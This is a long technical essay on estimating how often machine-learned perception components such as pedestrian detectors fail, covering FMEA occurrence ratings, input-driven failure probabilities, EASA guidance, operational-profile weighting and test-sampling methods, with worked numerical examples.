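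Several entries apply directly to the night row. At the data collection step, the template lists incomplete data as a failure and recommends deliberately sampling varied scenes, including rare ones. A data request can specify the time of day. At the validation step, an unrepresentative test set can give false confidence, so the team should test with independently collected data and under real conditions.

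The template leaves the occurrence column "unchanged from standard practice". In a process FMEA, that column rates how likely the process is to go wrong, so the team would rate how likely its data collection is to produce too few night scenes, which it can judge from previous collection campaigns. This is a more natural question than how often a model fails, but the answer is less directly related to failures on the road. If the team found that collection falls short once in ten campaigns, it still would not know how many pedestrians the resulting model misses.

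A listed practice may also do little to prevent its cause. For inadequate feature engineering (the choice and construction of a model's inputs), the template recommends documenting all data transformations. Good records help engineers trace a mistake afterwards, but they don't stop a team from choosing poor inputs. The AIAG and VDA criteria require controls that effectively prevent the failure, so documentation should lower the occurrence rating little, if at all.

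At the Torc event, the presenters said that teams using the method still have to carry out a hazard analysis and that the resulting scores let them compare defects. In their paper, they acknowledge that there are few examples of safety analysis applied to machine learning and that the method's benefits still need to be demonstrated.

The standard scores then proved ambiguous when applied to machine learning. In response, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) introduced severity, occurrence and detection criteria tailored to machine learning. It also added a step at the start for defining the problem and analysing system hazards, and another for constructing the reference labels. The labelling step gives label audits their own place in the worksheet. Tailored criteria should help teams score more consistently, but showing that a lower score goes with fewer failures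 would require field results.

### The German industry's doubts about FMEA for software

VDA, which helped write the handbook, has since published *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a non-binding guide that also covers AI models. The guide states that the latest version of FMEA has methodological limitations in evaluating software risks. It describes 15 methods of risk analysis and advises companies to combine them.

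An FMEA is limited to the functions and states that the team knows about. It misses risks from unspecified states, which VDA considers especially serious for software. The gap is wider for a learned component, because nobody can specify every scene it will meet. The usual advice on FMEA can widen it further. Omnex's 2019 training course, *AIAG-VDA FMEA Handbook for Practitioners and Facilitators*, teaches teams to keep failure causes realistic and not to consider extreme events. This keeps the worksheet for a brake valve to a sensible length, but a pedestrian model is often weakest in scenes too rare to appear in its training data.

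VDA also notes that software has no reliable failure probabilities, so risk cannot be estimated quantitatively in most cases, though a trained model does have a measured test error. VDA points out that FMEA-MSR does not make malfunctions less probable and evaluates only their effects and the response to them.

One of VDA's alternatives is a design review based on failure modes, which concentrates on what has changed in a design. Reviewers rate each risk as high, medium or low according to its potential effects, and generally do not consider occurrence when they set priorities. They work through all the risks they have identified. This would change little for the night row, because its action priority was high at every stage. Reviewers of a model with hundreds of known weaknesses would need another way to decide where to begin.

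### Does the score measure effort or frequency?

One objection to the design table is that it rewards effort rather than results. Suppose two teams adopt the same coverage targets, augmentation and label audits, but one model misses 2% of pedestrians at night and the other misses 0.5%. Rated on their controls alone, both teams receive a 6, although the first model is four times as likely to miss a pedestrian at night. A team with fewer controls but a better model could receive a worse rating than either.

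Defenders of the scale reply that it was never meant to measure frequency. Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain* says that an occurrence ranking is relative and has no absolute value, and that some subjectivity is unavoidable because teams apply FMEA to new designs. VDA QMC's slides likewise explicitly state that action priority ranks the need for action, not high, medium or low risk.

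This reply is persuasive about the label, but a ranking still has to put the rows in a sensible order. If the night row scores 6 and the low-sun row scores 8, engineers will tend to work on low sun first. If the camera actually misses 2% of pedestrians at night and only 0.5% against a low sun, and encounters equal numbers in both conditions, they would be starting with the smaller problem. The score is useful for ranking only to the extent that stronger controls go with fewer failures. Brake-valve manufacturers can check that against decades of warranty claims, but developers of learned components have much less experience to draw on.

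Accendo Reliability itself offers a partial solution. It advises teams to be as objective as possible and to use field history and previous test results. The pedestrian team can measure the error separately for night and low-sun scenes and check whether the results fall in the same order as its scores. If they don't, the team should find out why before relying on the scores.

Even when occurrence ratings are well ordered, they cannot be used as probabilities in a safety calculation. Engineers estimate how often a car will hit a pedestrian by combining failure probabilities. They cannot use a 6 from the design table, because the handbook's criteria for that score describe experience and controls and give no probability.

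## The view that random inputs give a fixed model a failure probability

Safety calculations require a failure probability. Some reliability specialists argue that even a frozen model has one, because its developers do not control which image it will receive next on the road, so nobody can predict when it will fail.

### Fixed programs and unpredictable inputs

Littlewood and Strigini made this argument in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), before the dispute over learned models. They accept that a program that fails on one input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. In their view, "systematic" describes only this mechanism, by which a fault turns into a failure. Safety engineers care about the failures that occur in use, which are uncertain because nobody knows all the future inputs or all the faults in the program. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that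 probabilities suit software failures as well as they suit hardware failures and human errors.

They assume that engineers would fix a program if they knew which inputs made it fail, but this is less true of a learned model. The pedestrian team had 100 failing images and could not be sure of fixing them all without causing new failures. The argument still holds, because even with a complete list of the images the model gets wrong, the team could not predict when a car will next encounter one.

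Systematic faults can also have very different rates. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces Adams's 1984 figures on faults in nine IBM software products. About a third of the faults were so hard to trigger that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Around 1% or fewer were in the most active class, where each caused a failure every 19 months on average. All of these were design faults, yet their rates differed by a factor of more than 3,000, presumably because ordinary use triggered some far more often than others.

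Littlewood and Strigini cite an analysis of FAA records that tentatively put the failure rates of some avionics software between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, though they warn that trustworthy data are extremely difficult to extract from those records. Because the estimates came from years of operation, they support the claim that software has a failure rate, but not that developers can establish that rate before release.

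### The failure probability as a sum

Let p(x) be the chance that the next image is x. Let e(x) be 1 if the model gets that image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The failure probability is then

P(failure) = Σ p(x) · e(x),

where the sum runs over every image that the camera could deliver. Only p(x) involves chance, because e(x) is fixed once the developers freeze the model.

Suppose that the camera could receive only four images:

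| Image | p(x) | e(x) | p(x) · e(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian in daylight | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian at night | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian against a low sun | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

The failure probability is 0.1%. On a route where the low-sun image is ten times as common and the empty road correspondingly rarer, the same model has a failure probability of 1%.

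The sum has too many terms to calculate one by one for a real camera, since even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible versions. The team can estimate the sum by drawing images independently from the operational profile and measuring the fraction the model gets wrong. If it gets 100 of 100,000 images wrong, the estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.12%.

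Machine-learning researchers call the same quantity the generalisation error under zero-one loss. A loss function gives each answer a penalty, and the generalisation error is the average penalty over the distribution of inputs. Zero-one loss gives a wrong answer a penalty of 1 and a right answer a penalty of 0. If the model is wrong with probability P, the average penalty is

1 × P + 0 × (1 − P) = P.

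Other loss functions do not have this property. Developers usually train a classifier with a loss that also depends on the model's confidence, because zero-one loss gives the learning algorithm too little guidance on how to adjust the values. An average training loss of 0.02 therefore does not mean that the model is wrong 2% of the time, and it is unsuitable as an occurrence figure.

For an ambiguous image, e(x) in the formula becomes the share of occasions on which the model's answer is wrong, a number between 0 and 1. For example, a dark shape in fog might be a person on one evening and a post on another, with the same pixels both times. The model gives the same answer on both evenings and is wrong on one of them.

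### What the average leaves out

Suppose one car's vision model makes errors on 0.1% of images, scattered across all kinds of scene. A second car's model fails to detect anyone in a wheelchair but makes no other errors, and wheelchair users appear in 0.1% of the images. Both models have a failure probability of 0.1%, but a wheelchair user who crosses in front of the second car is in far more danger than a 0.1% chance of failure would mean. The team would learn this only by looking at which images the model got wrong.

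Nor does the average show whether the errors are scattered or come in a row.

Zero-one loss also treats all mistakes alike. The team can instead set e(x) to 1 only for a dangerous mistake, such as missing a pedestrian in the car's path. The sum then gives the probability of one failure mode, as each row of an FMEA requires, but it is still a probability per image.

### Learned errors in the budget for random failures

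If learned errors have a probability, engineers must decide where to include it in the safety calculation. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) propose counting it toward the limit on dangerous random failures. The two engineers, from the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, regard machine learning as statistical fitting, like drawing a straight line through measurements but with a more complicated formula and much more data. A fitted boundary between two classes only approximates the true one, so some errors will remain.

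The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe read this as a warning about AI that corrects faults in a running control system. In their view, the warning does not apply to a learned model that performs the system's intended function, provided its behaviour is statistically predictable.

For a SIL 1 function, the failure probability per demand may not exceed 0.1. Braband and Schäbe suggest allowing 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the learned model. They illustrate the model's share with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. Measurements in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the system calls an object "left" if its measurement is no higher than a threshold z. The probability that it misclassifies a left object is

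α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ),

where m is the mean of the left group, σ is its standard deviation (its spread), and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

If both groups have a spread of 1, with means at 0 and 6 and the threshold midway at 3, then α = 1 − Φ(3) ≈ 0.00135, or about one object in 740. The error rate for right objects is the same by symmetry. Reducing both error rates to one in 10 million would require means about 10.4 apart, with the threshold 5.2 from each.

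| Distance between means | Probability of misclassifying an object |
|---|---|
| 3.9 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.00135 |
| 8.1 | 0.000025 |
| 10.4 | 0.0000001 |

In practice, the system has to learn the means and spreads from samples, and the estimates may be too favourable. Braband and Schäbe therefore calculate α from pessimistic confidence limits. They require α + 2γ to be at most 0.05, where γ is the chance that a true value lies beyond its limit. They suggest 0.025 for α and 0.0125 for γ.

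Suppose the system learns from 100 objects of each kind and again estimates means of 0 and 6 and spreads of 1. With γ at 0.0125, the left group's mean could be as high as 0.23 and its spread as high as 1.19. These values give a pessimistic α of about 0.0098, seven times the original estimate. Adding 2γ gives about 0.035, which is within the SIL 1 allowance. A SIL 4 function may fail on at most one demand in 10,000, and dividing that limit in the same way leaves 0.000025 for α and 0.0000125 for γ.

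The example relies on knowing that the measurements follow a normal distribution, which is why Braband and Schäbe call it academic. The assumption matters most at the lowest error rates, which depend on the far ends of the bell curve, where a sample of 100 objects has no measurements. If dirt on the sensor gave one object in 10,000 a meaningless reading, and half of those readings fell on the wrong side of the threshold, the error rate would be at least 0.00005 however far apart the means were, or 500 times the one-in-10-million figure.

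Braband and Schäbe attribute the errors to random behaviour of the software itself. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation fits a fixed model better, because it places the randomness in the inputs. Which explanation engineers use makes no difference to the average failure rate, but it matters when they add a backup. Suppose a car has two identical cameras and that, on each demand, each has a 0.001 chance of a hardware failure and a 0.001 chance that its model misses the pedestrian. If the hardware failures are independent, the chance that both cameras break is one in a million. But both models receive almost the same scene, so they will usually miss the same pedestrian. The second camera therefore does little to reduce the 0.001 chance of a miss, and engineers who assumed that the models' errors were independent, like the hardware failures, would greatly overestimate its benefit.

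Putzer had earlier proposed an hourly failure rate for AI, written λ_AI, at a 2019 functional safety meeting of the German standards organisation DKE. Braband and Schäbe describe it as similar to a hazard rate but object that Putzer gave no concise definition. The sum above could supply part of a definition, which would also need the number of inputs per hour and a rule for which sequences of errors count as a failure.

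Braband and Schäbe are cautious about using their own method. They see only two ways to avoid an extensive safety assessment. Developers can use AI where its errors have no critical consequences, or add a simpler conventional system that has the required SIL and checks every dangerous decision.

### EASA's guidance on model errors

EASA, the European aviation regulator, already asks for probabilities of this kind in its guidance. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), it acknowledges that safety assessments do not normally quantify software reliability. But for a learned component, it expects applicants to choose performance metrics that let them estimate the probability of each relevant failure mode. The estimate should be conservative where the safety assessment is quantitative. Pai found this position inconsistent with EASA's treatment of ordinary software.

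EASA outlines one way to estimate the failure probability. The applicant defines an error measure that reflects the hazard and calculates it on the development data to get the in-sample error. The error on new inputs, the out-of-sample error, will probably be higher, and the difference is the generalisation gap. If a model misses 0.06% of pedestrians in the development data and the applicant shows that the gap is at most 0.04 percentage points, the conservative estimate is 0.10%.

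Applicants can derive a limit on the gap from the model's complexity or from its results on separate data. If the limit is too high for the component to meet its target, EASA suggests constraining the learning process further or changing the system around the model. Applicants then work out how later processing changes the failure probability, since combining several outputs usually lowers it.

EASA warns that these errors are averages, so its procedure includes searching for operating conditions in which the error is unusually high, then taking measures such as restricting the system's use in those conditions. This search would reveal the model that misses every wheelchair user if the data contain enough wheelchair users. EASA also tells applicants who duplicate a function for reliability to check that the two copies' errors are uncorrelated.

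The guidance separates two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as too few low-sun images, and developers can reduce it with suitable data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and some of it will always remain. EASA addresses epistemic uncertainty through a rigorous learning process and asks applicants to account for aleatory uncertainty in any quantitative assessment. This looks like a compromise between the two views of learned errors, but a measured error rate combines errors from both sources. A pedestrian the model misses for lack of training images counts the same as one it misses because of sensor noise.

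EASA says in a footnote that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analyses is challenging and needs further investigation. Initially, the agency will accept no learned components at assurance levels A and B, the same limit set for the first edition of ARP6983.

Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds more AI techniques and systems that operate with little or no human supervision.

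### How well can anyone know the inputs?

Supporters of the systematic view and of the random-input view can agree on every fact about the man in the grey coat, including that nobody knows when his image will appear again. They disagree about whether anyone can know the distribution of inputs well enough to calculate a useful probability.

Engineers can find e(x) for an image by running the model and checking its answer. They can only estimate p(x), which depends on streets, weather and the habits of pedestrians. A reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and Littlewood conceded in 2000 that engineers could not test a program in one environment and use reliability models to predict its failures in another. Daniels and Tudor's leap-day program illustrates the same limit.

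An inaccurate profile matters more when the target failure probability is lower. Suppose the team's profile assigns 1% of the total probability to the wrong images. Since e(x) is never more than 1, the estimated failure probability can be wrong by at most one percentage point. A program that appears to miss 2% of lesions would actually miss between 1% and 3%, which is still far more informative than assuming it always fails. A pedestrian model with an estimated error of 0.1% could have a true error of 1.1%, eleven times as high. If an estimate met a target of one in 10 million, the true failure probability could still be about 100,000 times the target.

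These are worst cases, but they show why the random-input argument is persuasive for moderate failure probabilities and much weaker for very low ones. The operating environment also matters. The owner of a factory camera that inspects one type of part under fixed lighting can record its inputs for months and test the model on a random sample of them. A carmaker selling across a continent has no such record before release, so it must build a profile from what it knows about how often its customers drive at night, in rain or towards a low sun.

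## Weighting test error by how often each condition occurs

A carmaker can list the main conditions in which its cars encounter pedestrians and estimate how common each one is, even though it cannot list every image its cameras will receive. If it also measures the miss rate in each condition, it can calculate the average miss rate for any mix of those conditions.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) attributes the operational profile to John Musa, who used it in 1993 to quantify how people will operate a program.

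### One model, three miss rates

Let w be the share of pedestrian encounters that take place in a given condition, and m the share of those encounters in which the system fails to report the pedestrian. The overall miss rate is

P(miss) = Σ w · m,

where the sum runs over the conditions. This is the earlier sum over single images with similar inputs grouped together, and it counts whole encounters instead of images.

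Suppose the pedestrian team plans to sell the car in a dry region and a wet one. It starts with a test set that has equal numbers of encounters in each condition, and it measures the miss rates below.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of test set | Share in dry region | Share in wet region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1% | 25% | 80% | 60% |
| Night | 4% | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Low sun | 10% | 25% | 4% | 10% |
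| Heavy rain at night | 20% | 25% | 1% | 5% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **8.75%** | **2.0%** | **3.6%** |

For the dry region, the sum is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.0%, so the test set overstates the miss rate there by a factor of more than four. Zhao and colleagues note that developers normally collect balanced training data because they want the model to do well on every category. A balanced test set is still useful because it contains enough rare cases to measure, as long as the team applies the weights afterwards.

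Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how the mix of test cases affects measured accuracy, using a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the accuracy for each animal by its share of the German cat and dog population.

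The products in the sum also help with an FMEA, because they show which weakness causes the most misses. In the dry region, clear days account for 40% of all misses despite their low miss rate, and halving that rate would prevent more misses than eliminating those in heavy rain at night. In the wet region, heavy rain at night causes more misses than clear days do. An occurrence rating based on these figures is therefore valid only for the region whose profile the team used.

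A team that does not know how often each condition occurs can still put an upper limit on the overall miss rate, because an average cannot exceed its largest value. In this example, the overall miss rate can be no higher than 20%, whatever the mix of conditions. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, use this bound to argue that a detector that meets its target in every condition meets it under every mix, provided that each condition looks the same in operation as in the recorded data.

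### How finely to divide the conditions

That proviso is easy to break. Suppose the miss rate at night is 2% on lit streets and 10% on unlit roads, and three-quarters of the night test encounters were on lit streets, which gives the 4% average. If half of the night encounters in the wet region are on unlit roads, the miss rate at night there is 6%, and the overall rate is 4.1% instead of 3.6%, even though the team used the right share for night.

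Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the samples into smaller classes until all samples within a class are likely to have the same failure rate. Wiesbrock admits that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources and recommends making the classes as fine as possible. But finer classes leave fewer tests in each. Ten yes-or-no features, such as rain, darkness and street lighting, already give 1,024 combinations. Zhao and colleagues divide the input space even more finely, into tiny cells, and test the model's robustness to small changes within each cell.

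The team must also avoid multiplying shares that depend on each other. If 20% of encounters happen at night and 3% happen in heavy rain, the share that happen in heavy rain at night may not be 0.6%, because rain may keep more people indoors after dark. Specifying every such dependence by hand soon becomes unmanageable. With Wiesbrock's method, engineers provide only the overall share of each feature and describe how the features influence each other, and an algorithm calculates the shares of the combinations.

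### From a triggering condition to hazardous events per hour

ISO 21448, the road vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards from systems that have no fault. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) explains the standard's model of cause and effect. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in an element of the system, the element gives a wrong output, and this output may contribute to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. In the low-sun example, the wrong output is the missing report, and the hazardous behaviour is the failure to brake. An insufficiency can itself be a statistical property, as in the *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) example of an obstacle detector whose detection rate is too low.

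A wrong output does not always lead to a hazard. Abrecht and colleagues describe a model that has never seen a certain sign requiring drivers to stop. If the model mistakes this sign for another that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

To obtain an hourly figure, the team needs to know how often each condition brings the car and a pedestrian together. These illustrative figures for 1,000 hours of driving match the dry region's profile:

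| Condition | Hours | Encounters | Miss rate | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 700 | 80 | 1% | 0.8 |
| Night | 240 | 15 | 4% | 0.6 |
| Low sun | 40 | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Heavy rain at night | 20 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** | | **2.0** |

If only one miss in ten leads to hazardous behaviour, because a radar or the driver usually notices the pedestrian, the car behaves hazardously 0.2 times in 1,000 hours. That is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 200 times the upper limit for a SIL 2 function. This fraction may also vary with the condition. If half of the misses in heavy rain at night lead to hazardous behaviour, the total rises to 0.28 per 1,000 hours.

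Hours and encounters are not interchangeable as weights. In the table, heavy rain at night takes up 2% of the hours but only 1% of the encounters, because few people are out walking. A team that weighted by hours would calculate a miss rate of 2.46% instead of 2.0%. It would underestimate the miss rate if the most difficult conditions occurred when pavements were busy, as low sun may during the evening rush. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 distinguishes the occurrence of a triggering condition from exposure to a scenario in which the hazard can cause harm. Anyone who uses exposure to argue that a risk is low must account for the dependence between the two.

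### Where the frequencies come from

That study models driving scenarios with data from production vehicles. These are a better source than test cars because their owners choose when and where to drive. A carmaker could estimate the hours of heavy rain at night from wiper speed and the time of day, and the hours of low sun from the time and the car's position and heading. Pedestrian encounters are harder to count. If the car counts only the pedestrians its camera detects, it will record 80 of every 100 encounters in heavy rain at night, and the profile will give too little weight to the condition in which the model is weakest.

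Research datasets are a poor substitute for data on operating conditions. Patel and Jung tested detectors that find cars in lidar data, partly on the public nuScenes driving dataset. Its validation set has 6,019 frames, of which 74% show daylight without rain, 16% show rain in daylight and 10% show night. These shares describe the recording campaign and may not match the conditions a vehicle meets in operation. The rain label comes from a word in the scene description, so it does not give the rain's intensity or distinguish falling rain from a wet road. Patel and Jung do not estimate how often each condition occurs in operation, and leave that to the safety argument for the whole vehicle.

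### Few tests in rare conditions

Even with perfect frequencies, the team has only estimated the miss rates. If it tests n independent encounters in each condition, the variance of the overall estimate is

Σ w² · m(1 − m) / n.

Suppose the team tests whatever its cars happen to record and ends up with 10,000 encounters on clear days but only ten in heavy rain at night.

| Condition | Encounters tested | Share of variance, dry region | Share of variance, wet region |
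|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 10,000 | 14% | 1% |
| Night | 1,000 | 19% | 5% |
| Low sun | 100 | 32% | 17% |
| Heavy rain at night | 10 | 35% | 77% |

The standard error is 0.21 percentage points for the dry region and 0.72 for the wet region. Most of the uncertainty in the wet region comes from having only ten encounters in heavy rain at night, out of 11,110 in total. Adding 90 more of these would reduce the wet region's standard error to 0.40, while adding 10,000 encounters on clear days would barely change it.

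If the system's true miss rate in heavy rain at night is 20%, there is also an 11% chance that it detects all ten pedestrians in that condition. The team would then enter 0% for the condition and report an overall miss rate of about 2.6% for the wet region instead of 3.6%.

Errors in the frequencies add to the uncertainty in the overall miss rate, most of all for conditions where the miss rate is high. If heavy rain at night could account for 3% to 7% of encounters in the wet region, with the share of clear days changing to compensate, the overall miss rate could be 0.38 percentage points higher or lower. Zhao and colleagues give a variance formula that includes errors in both the frequencies and the error rates. It treats all of these quantities as independent, which can only be approximately true because the frequencies must add up to 1.

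Patel and Jung chose uncertainty thresholds for a detector in one condition and tested them in another. The detector discards any detection whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold, which they set to limit the average share of false detections among those it keeps. In one case, a threshold chosen to keep that share below 10% gave about 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. These figures don't cover missed cars, but they show that a result from clear weather may not hold in rain.

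That comparison treats every frame as separate evidence, but successive frames show nearly the same view. The 968 rain frames come from 24 scenes of about 20 seconds each, or eight minutes of rain. Patel and Jung could decide whether the target was met in 168 of 240 tests when they counted frames, but in only five when they counted each recorded sequence once. Each half of the rain data then held 9 to 12 scenes, whereas showing that the share is below 1% takes about 300 scenes, even if none contains a false detection.

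### Choosing which recordings to label

A company with a large, representative set of recordings, such as the factory with the fixed camera, doesn't need a list of conditions, because a random sample of the recordings gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. The main expense is labelling the sample. For example, a hospital may need biopsies to establish which of its scans show malignant tumours (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019, *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*).

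One of their methods uses the same weighted sum but groups images by the model's confidence instead of by weather and light. They put the 80% of images with the highest confidence in one group and divided the rest into two groups of 10%, then allocated 20% of the labels to the large group and 40% to each small group. With three well-trained models for handwritten digits, this cut the variance to between 20% and 38% of that of random sampling. But when they swapped some of the training labels, for example between 8 and 0, the variance rose to about three to four times that of random sampling, because the models gave wrong answers with high confidence. This is a serious drawback, since such a test should reveal when a model fits operating conditions poorly.

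Li and colleagues therefore prefer to pick a sample in which the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, the one just before its answer, are distributed much as they are in the whole collection. This method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision, although the saving fell to about 30% for a model that was nearly 99% accurate.

A representative sample of an accurate model's inputs contains few errors for engineers to study. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) proposes DeepEST, which deliberately picks images that the model probably gets wrong and then corrects the estimated error rate for this selection. In a simplified example, a collection of 10,000 images contains 1,000 suspicious ones and 9,000 others. The model misclassifies 100 of the suspicious images and nine of the others, so the true error rate is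 1.09%. A team labels 100 images from each group, so each suspicious image in the sample represents 10 images and each of the others represents 90. On average, the team finds 10 errors among the suspicious images and 0.1 among the others, which gives the correct total of 10 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 109 errors. A random sample of 200 images would contain only about two errors.

The weakness of this approach is that the estimate depends on whether the team happens to find a rare error. Most of the time, the team finds no errors among the unsuspicious images and estimates an error rate of about 1.0%. About one time in ten, it finds one, which counts as 90 errors and raises the estimate to about 1.9%. The estimate is correct on average, but it is slightly too low in most tests and much too high in the others.

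In the 2021 experiments, DeepEST's estimates were about as precise as those of other methods, and it found far more errors. One digit-recognition model was wrong on 95 of 10,000 images. With 200 labeled images, the version of DeepEST that found the most errors found 45 on average, while random sampling found two. In one series of 30 random samples, 18 contained no errors, so the model appeared perfect in those samples.

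*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a larger comparison by the same researchers, tested eight methods on 11 models. DeepEST usually found the most errors but was among the worst at estimating the error rate. Most of the other methods estimated it about equally well, and the estimates from simple random sampling improved most steadily as the number of labels grew. A team that needs an occurrence figure should therefore start with random sampling, and use DeepEST when it wants to find errors to learn from.

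Later work tries to make targeted labelling more dependable. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that random sampling is already unbiased, so a targeted method is worthwhile only if it reduces the variance. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses cases where the uncertainty scores guiding the labelling are poor, which was also the problem with Li and colleagues' confidence groups. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) use an algorithm that learns from the data how to turn such scores into a labelling plan, and test it on several kinds of data, including tissue images from breast cancer patients.

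*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) builds on a classical rule that gives each group labels in proportion to its size and to the spread of its results. For the dry region, this rule would assign about 3% of the tests to heavy rain at night, three times its share of encounters. With the same number of tests, the variance would be about a fifth lower than with random sampling, which is a modest gain. The team would also need a rough idea of the miss rates beforehand.

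*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model that labels the whole collection. Its labels reduce the variance of the estimate, while human labels on a chosen subset keep the estimate unbiased. In tests on two image collections with 500 human labels, random sampling beat an older targeted method, and the new method generally beat both. The new method also provides confidence intervals, though these are strictly valid only for large samples. The image tests estimated the average of a confidence-based loss, not a failure probability.

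All these estimates apply only to the collection the team draws its images from. If the recordings contain no heavy rain at night, the team can't find the 20% miss rate for that condition, whichever images it labels.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The most serious objection to the weighted sum is that it gives zero weight to every condition missing from the list. The shares in the pedestrian team's table add up to 100% without including smoke from a field fire or a person carrying a large mirror. The true miss rate in such scenes could be anything up to 100%.

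One reply is to estimate how common the missing conditions are from the rate at which new ones turn up. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen, and Li and colleagues mention a proposal by Böhme to treat software testing in the same way. A standard tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It puts the probability that the next observation is of an unseen kind at

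(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

If the team classifies 5,000 randomly chosen encounters and ten conditions appear only once, about 0.2% of future encounters will involve a condition absent from the sample. Even if the system missed every pedestrian in those encounters, the dry region's miss rate would rise only from 2.0% to about 2.2%.

The estimate depends on how the team defines a condition. If the team describes scenes in so much detail that no two are alike, every condition appears once and the estimated unseen share is 100%. If it uses only "day" and "night", the estimate is zero and uninformative. The encounters must also be a random sample of future use, and somebody has to notice when a scene is new. As with other errors in the profile, an unseen share of even 0.2% would be far too large for a target of one miss in a million encounters.

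The team could also reserve part of the target for unknown conditions. With a limit of 3%, it could set aside 0.5 percentage points and require the error from listed conditions to stay below 2.5%. The dry region would pass and the wet one would fail. The size of the reserve needs a justification, so this approach works best with an estimate of the unseen share. If ten conditions each appeared exactly once in 5,000 encounters, the estimated unseen share would be 0.2%, and the reserve would be large enough even if the model made an error on every unseen encounter. With 40 such conditions, the estimate would be 0.8%, and the reserve would be too small to cover that worst case.

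ISO 21448 has a similar requirement but does not prescribe the arithmetic. According to Abrecht and colleagues, manufacturers must validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, then monitor vehicles in the field to check that estimate and identify new risks. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee and Gansch, 2023) describes a way to search for the missing conditions. Adee and Gansch build a probabilistic model of how the known conditions affect a sensor, and use statistical tests to find scenes that the model does not explain. Experts examine those scenes for new triggering conditions, add them to the model and repeat the test. The team must then move each new condition from the reserve to the list, estimate its frequency and measure its miss rate.

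## Adding local robustness evidence to the operational profile

Even a well-weighted test set checks the model only on the images it contains. The pedestrian model might recognise a woman in one image and miss her in a nearly identical one because the sensor added a little noise. Zhao and colleagues therefore also test a model on many slightly altered versions of each example and weight the results by the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same team, extends the method to larger images and to robots.

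### What one test image leaves out

A model is robust around an image if small changes to the image do not change its answer. Neural networks often lack this robustness, so a change that a person would hardly notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Test error does not measure robustness, because an image that the model classifies correctly counts as one correct answer even if the model gets 40% of its slightly altered versions wrong.

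The method counts an altered image as correct only if the model gives the image's true label, because a model can be robust without being reliable. For example, a classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust but mislabels every image of anything else.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, an early draft of the longer paper, Zhao, Huang and colleagues make three criticisms of test accuracy as evidence of reliability. The test set rarely matches the operational profile, it covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and it provides no robustness evidence. The small coverage matters less than they suggest, because if a team draws its test images at random from the profile, the precision of the result depends on how many images it draws. A sample of 100,000 gives practically the same confidence interval whether the camera could deliver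 a billion different images or 10³⁰¹⁰. Robustness evidence is more valuable when the test images are not a random sample, or when the images in use will be slightly noisier than the test images.

### Building the estimate cell by cell

The researchers demonstrate the method on a problem set by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square, given by two numbers between 0 and 1, and the model assigns it to one of two classes. The points could represent traffic lights, and the dangerous mistake would then be classifying a red light as green. The method can be set to count only the dangerous mistakes, but the example counts mistakes in both directions.

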